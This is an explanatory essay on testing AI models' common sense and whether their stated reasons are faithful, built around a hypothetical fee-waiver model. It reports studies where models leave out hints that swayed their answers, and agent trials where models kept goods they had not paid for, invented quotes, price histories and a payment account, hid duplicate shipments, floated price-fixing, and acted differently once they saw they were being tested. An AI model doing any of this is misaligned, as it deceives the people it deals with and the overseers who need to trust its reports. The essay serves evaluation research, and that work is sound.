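A *faithful explanation* is a stated reason that reports what actually produced the decision. Beger and colleagues checked whether the rule each model stated described the grid it had drawn. It did in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. Mitchell, a member of the team, takes this as evidence that the rules are faithful. But in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* she calls stated rules only a "first approximation" to why a model gave an answer.

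A stated reason can match a decision without having produced it. Suppose the fee model refuses to waive the Adeyemis' fee and gives the missing signature on their letter as the reason. The signature is missing and the rule requires one, so the reason matches the refusal. But if the model waives the fee for the Millers, whose letter is identical except for the surname, then the surname made the difference and the stated reason is unfaithful.

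### Planting a hint

Researchers measure the faithfulness of a model's explanations by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Young looked for the hint in the models' intermediate steps. Five of the six hints were in words. One claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The sixth changed the order of the options, and Young left it out of the main comparison because it rarely worked. The measure was

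faithfulness rate = swayed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all swayed answers.

The five worded hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, and by its ratings the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly more faithful. Young also scored the same answers with a second method, which first searched for words that suggested the hint, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table compares the two methods, in per cent.

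| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A tag in the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion ranks second from bottom in one column and top in the other. Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the word search counted any mention. A model can mention the professor in passing, then argue from chemistry and reach the professor's answer. Whether that counts as an admission depends on the definition, so a single faithfulness rate means little without an account of how it was measured.

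Most models scored low on the hint about an earlier answer, and a similar situation can arise at the fee desk. When the daughter writes a second time, her file will contain the first refusal. The model might refuse again because of that entry but give the signature rule as its reason. The company can test for this by sending the same letter with and without the earlier refusal on file.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate. In December 2025, 11 models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 per cent of trials overall, with GPT-5.2 at 2.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.5 per cent. But the overall rate includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model ignored. Young's rate is a better measure of faithfulness because it excludes those trials.

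When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 per cent of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question mentions hints, and the model can reread the text before it replies, so a "yes" doesn't show what influenced its first answer.

When instructed to report hints, the models mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but in a separate test they also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that contained none. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and the models followed the misleading hints more often. If the company's prompt told the fee model to declare every outside influence, clerks would spend much of their time reading about influences that did not exist. Telling the models that somebody was monitoring their reasoning made no reliable difference.

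*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues significantly more often than models that answer immediately, even after allowing for false reports. *CRoS* (2026) improves the experiment by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and by asking for open answers instead of a choice among four. If the model then gives the wrong answer the cue suggests, it is unlikely to have guessed it.

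Reading several explanations can reveal a recurring fault even if some of them omit it. Suppose an earlier refusal on file influences ten of a model's decisions, and each explanation has an independent 35.5 per cent chance of mentioning it. The chance that all ten omit it is 0.645¹⁰, or about one in eighty, so somebody who read them all would probably find the problem. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint about its earlier answer in only 13.9 per cent of cases. At that rate, the chance that all ten omit it would be more than one in five. Someone who receives only one explanation can't tell from either figure whether it is faithful.

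### Reasoning that the customer never sees

The explanation in a letter may leave out some of the reasoning behind it. Young searched the models' working and their final answers separately for words related to the hint. On average, these words appeared in the working about 87.5 per cent of the time and in the answer about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent.

Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has little room for reasons, though a refusal letter has more. Either way, the company should keep the model's working, if it can get it, and not judge the model by its letters alone.

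A tester often cannot see the reasoning a model produced before it answered. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases before the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess each case and predict the ruling. Depending on the prompt, OpenAI charged for an average of 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of internal reasoning per case, more than the length of the assessment itself. OpenAI does not release that reasoning. It may provide a short summary, but with the simplest prompt half the summaries were empty. The researchers therefore evaluated only the assessments, and they warn that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

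### Good reasons and right decisions

Three senior law students, trained in the Court's case law, marked the assessments on 22 of the cases. They gave each step of the legal argument up to five points for completeness, compared with the Court's own judgment. A prompt that spelled out the proper steps raised the average from 3.95 to 4.45 but did not improve the predictions. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 predicted 77 per cent of the rulings correctly, the same score it would have got by predicting a violation every time. Across 60 assessments, the marks had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was right (0.08).

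With so few cases, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Some wrong predictions may also be reasonable, because the model did not have the parties' arguments that the Court had. Still, the result is a reason not to approve the fee model just because its letters are well argued, since a better prompt could improve the letters without changing the decisions.

One case concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Türkiye. The Court accepted that such papers differ from published books. Somebody could hide messages in a thick pile of photocopies, and prison staff can't reasonably check every page. Both of the GPT-5.4 assessments that the students saw scored only 2 for the step that weighs the restriction against its purpose. Raina and colleagues suggest that the model missed tacit knowledge of what a prison needs to run. This is one reading of one case, but that kind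 of gap matters at the fee desk, where a clerk understands the signature rule partly because she knows how branches work and how people cheat.

Every paragraph number the model cited in its assessments was real, and it found more than 80 per cent of the supplied factual paragraphs that the Court had relied on. It also cited more paragraphs than the Court did, about 21 per case compared with 13. These citations show that the model found relevant facts, but not how much weight it gave them. Similarly, a refusal letter that mentions the death certificate shows that the model found the certificate, but not how much it counted in the decision.

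Raina and colleagues also tested whether models could do the marking, by having GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 mark the same assessments by the same criteria. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like κ, allows for chance. On how complete each step was, alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. The models' marks correlated only weakly with the students' average marks (0.16 to 0.33).

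The students' alpha was low even though their marks were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. Nearly all the marks were high, so chance alone would have produced much of that agreement. Their average also distinguished poorly between letters, so no judge could have correlated strongly with it. However, the models and the students ranked the three prompts in the same order. The company could therefore use model judges to compare two versions of its prompt, but it should not treat their agreement on a particular letter as a substitute for a lawyer's opinion.

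### Swapping activity between two versions of a sentence

A model's stated reasons are part of its output and are shaped by the same training as its decisions. Researchers can study the model's internal calculations instead of relying on those reasons. A language model processes text in layers, each containing *attention heads* that carry information from earlier words to the current one. For any given text, a head produces a list of numbers, called its activity. Anyone who runs an open model can record those numbers, replace them or set them to zero.

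*Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, by the psychologists Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, examines what makes some models' everyday reasoning resemble people's. One problem reads, "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." The solver has to choose whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move the painting.

The researchers changed each problem in two ways. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the problem's structure and its right answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes only its content, so the right answer should stay the same. These are minimal pairs like those in the car-wash tests, but the researchers used them to sort the parts of the model.

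They ran the model on the original problem while giving one head the activity it had shown on a changed version. Everything else stayed as it was. They then measured how far the swap moved

*D* = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer),

which is positive when the model prefers the right answer. If the swap from the "mountain" version moves *D* a long way, that head passes on information about content. If the swap from the "South" version has the larger effect, the head passes on information about structure. Repeating this for every head over many problems gave each one a score for content and a score for structure. (The paper often calls the heads "neurons".)

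Finally, they switched heads off by setting their activity to zero, starting with those most specialised in content or in structure, and checked whether the model's answers still resembled people's. They also switched off heads chosen at random for comparison, because damaging any part of a model may change its answers.

### What carried the likeness to people

The human answers came from 142 people, who chose the right ending 71 per cent of the time. The problems were about directions and about objects moving, breaking, getting wet or changing temperature. Of 46 models, gemma-4-12b resembled people most closely. It was right 61 per cent of the time and did worse on the same kinds of problem as people did. For instance, both were less accurate when asked whether a nearby painting was north or south than when asked about a distant city.

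The strongest models were more accurate than people and less like them. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 87 per cent, and both avoided many of the mistakes people made. A company that wanted a model similar to people would have preferred gemma-4-12b, which made more mistakes than either.

Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people and gave them a second try at the problems they had failed. They tended to make the same mistake again, and some wrote justifications for it, so people's errors were not just lapses of attention. Two of the problems differed only in whether coffee or stew was on the table when Ali turned on the stove. For the coffee, 79 per cent of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent did for the stew.

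The stew answer may not be a mistake. A reader told that there is stew on the table and that Ali has turned on the stove could sensibly suppose that he is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems contain some ambiguity. In this one, the supposedly irrelevant word may evoke real knowledge about what people do with stew.

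In gemma-4-12b, the activity of the content heads, which respond to what a problem is about, better predicted which problems people would find hard than the activity of the structure heads did. Switching off even a few content heads made the model's answers less like people's. Switching off structure heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off random heads did. Combined results from 15 models showed the same pattern. In these tests, the models resembled people mainly because of their content heads.

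The positions of the heads may explain part of this result. The content heads tended to sit in earlier layers than the structure heads, and damage to an early layer affects everything calculated after it. The comparison with random heads doesn't fully rule this out, because those heads came from all over the rest of the model. Random heads from the same layers would make a stricter comparison. The prediction result supports the same conclusion without any damage to the model, which makes it less likely that position explains everything.

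### Pattern matching in people

Critics often describe language models as pattern matchers, meaning that they respond to familiar combinations of words instead of working out what would happen. Someone who works it out should do equally well with a painting and a mountain, whereas a pattern matcher may do well with only one, because its response depends on every detail in the description, including those that shouldn't matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they contrast plausible wording with human judgement.

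By this standard, people were pattern matchers too. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people use familiar patterns because everyday problems are open-ended and the details usually matter. They claim that quick everyday judgements in both people and models depend heavily on content. They don't deny that people can reason abstractly, since someone who has put the painting on the wrong side can stop, think again and see the mistake. Nor do they claim that models lack abstract knowledge, since they found heads that respond to structure.

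The evidence for the human half of that claim is indirect. The researchers could not swap the activity of one small part of a person's brain between two versions of a sentence, as they did with the heads. They infer a shared mechanism from similar answers and from a mechanism they observed only in the models. This inference is close to the ascription fallacy that Da Pelo and colleagues described in the case of Centaur. It is safer to conclude only that dependence on content does not distinguish models from people, so finding it in a model does not show that the model reasons in an alien way.

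The electricity company needs to know which details the model responds to, and the term "pattern matching" doesn't specify them. The company's best clerk may also work by recognising patterns. She has seen many bereavements, so she spots one at once, but she may be slower to see that an account holder who is at sea for six months can't sign either. A model that handles deaths better than sea voyages would share her weakness, and her colleagues would know to look for it. A model that responds to the word "executor" also matches patterns, but they are different from hers.

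The ConceptARC results seem to conflict with this, since people gave abstract rules more often than models did. But the tasks were very different. To solve a ConceptARC puzzle, people have to study several examples, find what they have in common and draw the result. In the stove problem, they read three short sentences and picked one of two endings. People may well form an abstract rule when a task requires one and rely on familiar content when it doesn't. A clerk reading a fee letter could do either, depending on how busy the clerk is and how strange the letter is.

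### Using internal evidence at the fee desk

If the company ran an open model, it could try the swapping method on its own letters. It would compare the daughter's letter with one in which her father is alive and find the heads through which his death affects the decision. It could then check whether the same heads respond when he is in a coma or at sea. If they did, and switching them off made the model decide in all three cases as if he could sign, the company would have some evidence that the model treats all three as cases of someone who can't sign. That would give it a reason to expect sensible decisions about other people who can't sign, which is hard to get from testing letters one at a time.

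Studdiford and Lupyan used problems of a few short sentences with two possible endings. A real letter runs to a page or more, arrives with a long prompt, and gets a written reply. The effect of a death could be spread over hundreds of attention heads, or over other kinds of components that their experiment did not sort. A reasoning model would also produce thousands of tokens of working, any of which could carry the information.

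A company that rents its model over the internet can't test the model's internal activity, because the developer shares only the text and sometimes a few probabilities. Studdiford and Lupyan lacked the same access to their most accurate models, so they couldn't tell whether those models did better by reasoning more abstractly or by matching better patterns. The company could ask the developer to run the test, but it would then have to rely on the developer's report of the result.

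Researchers also have no agreed sign of common sense to look for inside a model. A head that responds to "North" is useful to a researcher who has already decided that direction should matter and the painting should not. Similarly, before the company could say whether a head was responding to the right thing, it would have to decide, as it does for its minimal pairs, that a coma should be grouped with a death and a change of surname should not.

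## Trials and records of models doing real work

Most of the tests described above give a model one complete case and end when it answers. A model working at a fee desk then has to update the account, write to the customer and handle her reply, so it can fail in ways that a single question would not reveal.

A manager might tell an electricity company's model to close the accounts of customers who have died. One of these customers has a widow who still lives in the house. Nobody tells the model to keep her electricity on, just as nobody would tell a clerk. A test question about this would have to mention the widow, which would give away most of the answer. In real work, the model has to check who lives at the address without being prompted.

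Mistakes also build on one another. If the model records the daughter as the account holder when she is only the executor, the next bill goes to her, followed by a reminder and a late fee in her name. Each of these later steps is correct given the record. If its mistakes were independent, a model that got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete 3,000 steps without a mistake only about one time in twenty. In a long job, a model also has to notice its mistakes and repair them.

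If the model refuses a customer a waiver, he may write back and claim that someone on the phone promised it to him. A clerk would ask who promised it, but a model trained to please the person it is talking to may agree without asking.

### Constraints that nobody mentions

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can use software to act, respect what a user has left unsaid. Each of its 205 scenarios starts with a request that looks simple, but the right solution depends on an unstated requirement, such as somebody's privacy, an accessibility need or the risk of a catastrophe. The agent can discover this requirement by exploring its simulated surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3 per cent of the scenarios.

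A language model also simulates the surroundings from a written description, so the simulator may have caused some of the failures. The pass rate would be easier to interpret alongside people's results on the same scenarios, because people also miss things that nobody mentions.

Agents also often answer the literal question and miss the need behind it, which *AURA* (2026) tries to fix. If the daughter asks whether her father's account is closed, she probably also wants to know whether her mother will still have electricity. Before the agent uses any tool, the system guesses what the user needs beyond the literal question and scores the gap between the two. The agent is given more checks to make when the gap is larger. On 100 test questions, an agent with this step scored 0.07 higher on covering implicit needs than an agent without it. The gain was small but statistically reliable overall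 and in three of the four simulated settings.

A company that wrote its own scenarios of this kind would need some with no hidden constraint. In the car-wash experiments, models often chose to take the car even when the errand was only to buy a gift card. A fee model that made the same error might refuse to close any dead customer's account in case somebody still lived at the address.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

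Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests agents over a much longer job. A model starts with 500 dollars and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, moves stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

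GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of 15,515 dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars, roughly four times as much, though ordinary people who took the test might earn far less. Claude Opus 5 averaged 11,182 dollars, with a margin of 2,094 either way, so its small lead over Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 10,937, could be due to variation between runs.

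The balance doesn't show how a model treated the people it dealt with, so the table lists scores alongside conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Some of this conduct occurred in a version of the test in which several models compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
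|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competitors' quotes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six competitive runs. At one point it identified fixing prices with its competitors as a possible breach of American law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

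Under the instructions, only each model's bank balance counts. A human manager given this instruction by an employer wouldn't normally take it as permission to keep goods she hadn't paid for, because she would assume the usual limits still applied. On that reading, the models missed an unstated constraint. But the same manager might bluff freely in a board game, and a model that realises it is in a simulation could be making the same distinction.

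According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was being tested and remembered details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test's designers had planned for bankruptcies and refund demands. But it placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and bargained weakly, and it came twelfth.

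This makes the results harder to apply to real work. A model that cheats simulated suppliers might treat real ones honestly, and one that is suspicious throughout a test might handle a real complaint normally. The electricity company could have the same problem if its test letters look like tests. A model could also treat a real bereavement as a test.

### Anthropic's office shop

A real shop avoids part of this problem. In *Project Vend*, Claude's developer Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging program. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

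Claudius found suppliers of unusual products quickly and refused orders for harmful ones, but it lost money. When an employee offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged 3 dollars for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get one free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. After a joke request for a tungsten cube made metal cubes popular, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

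Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. When one employee pointed out that employees made up 99 per cent of its customers, Claudius called this a good point and said it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address, and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Claudius later made up a meeting in which the team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke, and then it returned to normal. Anthropic could not establish the cause. The set-up had misled Claudius in some respects, for example by telling it that its Slack messages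 were emails, but a person misled in that way would still know whether they could wear clothes.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) calls the company's agents "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves, citing weak long-term planning and general judgement. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent invented a credit scheme for its happy hour that amounted to lending customers money on terrible terms.

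### Newer models and a checklist

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now browse the web, see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers, collect payment before ordering and set itself reminders. Anthropic also made it follow a procedure that required it to research the price and delivery time before replying to a new request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. The shop largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

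Anthropic considers the compulsory procedure one of the most effective changes. Its effect cannot be isolated, however, because the models and tools were also newer and the customers, who were employees, had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It and Claudius sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots.

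Several of the remaining failures began when someone made a claim or a proposal. An employee said his whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and then suggested "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius accepted the vote without evidence and announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the person who had reported the theft a job as a guard at 10 dollars an hour, below California's minimum wage. Both agents also agreed to set a price for onions months in advance, which a 1958 American law prohibits.

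The table sorts failures from both trials by whether a sensible person with the same tools and notes would have made the same mistake. The notes matter because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Other people might classify some of the failures differently.

| Incident | Would a sensible person do it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an offer of $100 for a $15 product | No | Common sense |
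| Demanding payment from unknown thieves | No | Common sense |
| Appointing a chief executive on an unsupported claim | No | Common sense |
| Inventing a payment account | No | Making up facts |
| Selling cubes below cost | Perhaps, if the cost was hard to find | Tools and procedure |
| Restoring discounts after dropping them | Perhaps, if the notes left out the decision | Memory |
| Offering a guard too little | Perhaps, if new to California | Knowledge of local law |
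| Agreeing to the onion contract | Yes | Specialist legal knowledge |

Of these incidents, the onion contract is the weakest evidence about common sense, since hardly any shopkeeper has heard of that law. The vote matters more to the electricity company, because customers will also tell its model about promises and permissions that the model can't verify. Better records would help with the discounts, but a model that accepts whatever it is told would add false claims to them.

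Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, which led them to decide as a friend who wants to be nice would. Its employees were also unusual customers, because they enjoyed tricking the shop. Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal for further testing, and the reporters there enjoyed tricking it too. According to Futurism, the agents at the newspaper started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. Trials with people determined to trick the system overstate how often ordinary customers would cause such trouble, though some people who want a fee cancelled will be nearly as determined.

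### A shop with human employees

In April 2026 Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco and its human staff. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report from etailment, says that after five months little more than $60,000 of a $100,000 budget remained. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about as much. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

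Luna, an AI store manager, gave employees days off freely and issued no warning in 27 recorded cases of lateness. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and that someone had to remind it of the policy before the dismissal.

Each kind reply to a late employee might look sensible on its own. A human manager would probably have noticed the pattern well before the seventeenth time, because she would remember the earlier times. A test that showed Luna one message at a time would have missed this failure, and might have rated Luna's replies as tactful. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the employees paid attention to it.

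Andon Labs' founder, Lukas Petersson, welcomes Luna's friendliness but points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. A company that chose a model by its Vending-Bench balance might therefore get one that treats staff and customers more harshly than the company wants.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office the Trump administration set up to cut spending, used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that the engineer Sahil Lavingia started work on 17 March and wrote the tool the next day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and Lavingia said nobody could check 90,000 contracts by hand in that time.

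DOGE's AI tool for reviewing Veterans Affairs contracts labelled them "munchable" if they seemed unnecessary. ProPublica analyzed the code and found that the tool had marked a contract for internet service, which the department obviously needs. The instructions told the model to cancel anything not "directly supporting patient care", without the knowledge it needed to apply that phrase. *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a version of the analysis in Orlando Advocate, shows that the instructions also exempted computer infrastructure that directly supports care, but whether that includes an internet connection is a matter of interpretation.

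Unclear and conflicting instructions, which ProPublica blames for this error, only partly explain it. Someone who has worked in a hospital would know that it can't function without the internet, and would question an instruction that seemed to require cutting off access. Common sense is most useful when following an instruction literally would lead to an absurd result. To find out how much the model was at fault, someone would have to give the same instructions and contracts to people who know the department.

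The tool made another error that can't be blamed on the instructions. According to a ProPublica account republished by Truthout, it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The repeated figure suggests a single recurring fault, which a reviewer could have found by checking a few of the values against the contracts. The tool used cheap models that were already outdated in 2025, so the error is weak evidence of how current models read contracts.

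The labels' effect depended on how people used them. According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, another republication, the department said that its employees reviewed contracts several times before cancelling or shrinking them. If those reviews were thorough, the tool only suggested which contracts to cut, and employees decided. GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files* puts the number of cancelled contracts at about 600, including some for gene-sequencing devices used in cancer research. That number is not a count of the tool's errors, because employees may have rejected some of its suggestions and had their own reasons for accepting others.

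### Humanities grants and one short question

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in total. Two DOGE staffers, Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh, had chosen them with the help of ChatGPT. Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) gives the question they asked it about each grant: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The prompt required an answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No".

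IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* reports that Fox testified he had not defined the term for ChatGPT and did not know how the model interpreted it. The model flagged projects because their descriptions mentioned race, religion, gender or sexuality. It received only brief descriptions from a spreadsheet, which SDNY Blog, a legal site, calls "cursory", and not the full applications.

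Much of this went wrong because of how the prompt was written. A study of a Black church in the 1920s does relate in some way to diversity, so "yes" is a defensible answer when the question is whether it relates "at all". An assistant who knew that a scholar could lose her grant over a "yes" might have asked what the staffers were looking for. The prompt didn't tell ChatGPT about that consequence, and the required format left no room for a question. The electricity company would make a similar mistake if it asked its model whether a letter "relates at all to" a missing signature and refused a waiver whenever the answer was yes.

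Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that people were involved at every stage and that the agency's chairperson signed the termination notices. But the court found that DOGE's officials had exercised decisive authority over the selection, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had experience in the humanities or in reviewing grants. Under the British guidance on automated decisions described earlier, a human reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations. A reviewer who doesn't know how the system interprets its main term would struggle to meet that standard.

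In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful and unconstitutional. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, reports that she found violations of free speech and equal protection (ACLS, 2026). She held that using ChatGPT did not excuse presumptively unconstitutional conduct. She objected that the government had selected grants by viewpoint and without legal authority, and that objection would have stood even if all of ChatGPT's answers had been accurate. The ruling is therefore much better evidence of how officials used the model than of the model's judgement.

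The outcome also reveals little about the model's choices. The Verge Today's *Doge chatgpt grants canceled* (2026) says the two staffers eliminated 97 per cent of the agency's grants. If that figure is right, almost any selection method would have produced nearly the same list.

### A food bank among the tourist attractions

In August 2023 Microsoft's travel site published a list of 15 things to do in Ottawa, and an editor failed to catch that the city's food bank was third. According to CBS News' *Microsoft pulls computer-generated article that recommended tourists visit the Ottawa Food Bank*, the entry described the charity's work and then advised tourists to "consider going into it on an empty stomach".

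The sentence seems to have come from the charity. CTV News Ottawa's *Microsoft removes article recommending 15 things to do in Ottawa* quotes the food bank's website: "Life is challenging enough. Imagine facing it on an empty stomach." The charity was asking readers to sympathise with hungry people. Changing a few words left the sentence grammatical but turned it into something like a restaurant tip.

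Many people took this for a typical language-model failure, but Microsoft said it had not used a large language model. In a statement reproduced by HKCERT (2023), Hong Kong's computer-security response centre, the company said that "algorithmic techniques with human review" had produced the article, and it blamed human error. A journalist who had found other nonsensical articles on the site doubted that anyone had reviewed them properly. If Microsoft's account is accurate, the case is an example of automated publishing and is not evidence about language models. The electricity company can still learn from the editor's mistake, which was either not reading the page or reading it only for spelling and style.

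### Counting the cases that went well

Failures like these are reported because they are striking, while ordinary successes, such as a vending agent selling a can of cola at a fair price, go unreported. A company therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often a model fails. Even a large number of errors is hard to interpret without a total. A thousand misread contracts would be about 1 per cent of 90,000 but 10 per cent of 10,000.

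The cases also seldom include people doing the same work. Human shopkeepers give unwise discounts too, and managers forget their own policies. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell which of the model's mistakes a clerk would also make, so readers can easily judge the model too strictly or too leniently.

A field experiment that assigns real cases at random to a model or a person can show how many wrong decisions the model makes and how that compares with people. Suppose the electricity company divided its two thousand yearly bereavement letters equally between its model and its clerks, and an independent reviewer checked every decision without knowing who had made it. If the reviewer found 25 wrong decisions by the clerks and 10 by the model, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The company would then have good reason to prefer the model for such letters, even if its worst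 mistake looked foolish. A shadow trial, in which the model's decisions are recorded but not carried out, should come first because the experiment exposes real families to the model's mistakes.

Such an average could still hide a weakness in rare cases. If one request in every ten thousand involves a coma, as supposed earlier, even an experiment that covered all 200,000 of the company's yearly requests would give the model only about ten such letters.

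## Testing one decision before it is handed over

A year of real requests includes too few that mention a coma to test the model on such cases, and letters written for a test may leave out whatever makes real requests difficult. The electricity company therefore needs to combine several kinds of evidence before it lets the model decide fee waivers. The plan below illustrates one way to do this, using invented numbers, and is not an established standard. A decision that could make someone lose a home or a job would need stricter limits.

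### The claim and its limits

The company writes down a claim narrow enough to test, because "the model has common sense" is too vague. The claim is that this version of the model, with this prompt, can decide requests in English to waive late fees, will make no more mistakes than the clerks do, and will not keep making the same serious mistake. A mistake is serious if the company demands something impossible from a customer or gives account details to somebody with no right to them. Wrongly charging fifteen pounds is an ordinary mistake, because the company can refund it.

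The company sets the limit for each test before it sees any results, because a manager who wants the project to go ahead could otherwise find a reason to accept a slightly worse figure. It also writes down beforehand that two serious mistakes of the same kind will stop the hand-over, unless the clerks make that mistake just as often. One mistake could be a slip, but a second on a similar letter suggests a pattern.

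### Letters, judges and first results

The company draws 500 letters at random from its archive and adds 300 unusual ones. Some of the unusual letters come from the complaints file or are based on the strangest requests clerks remember, and staff write the rest. The company keeps the two groups separate because only the random letters can be used to estimate how often the model would be wrong in ordinary work.

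Two clerks and a person who has settled a relative's accounts judge each of the 800 letters independently, without seeing the model's decision. All three agree on 650. A policy manager and a complaints lawyer resolve another 110 by clarifying the rule, but they cannot resolve the last 40. Most of those concern fees more than a year old, so the company decides that a person will handle requests about fees that old.

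The model and a second group of clerks then decide the remaining 760 letters.

| | Ordinary letters (490) | Unusual letters (270) |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 15 | 24 |
| Clerk wrong | 20 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 6 |

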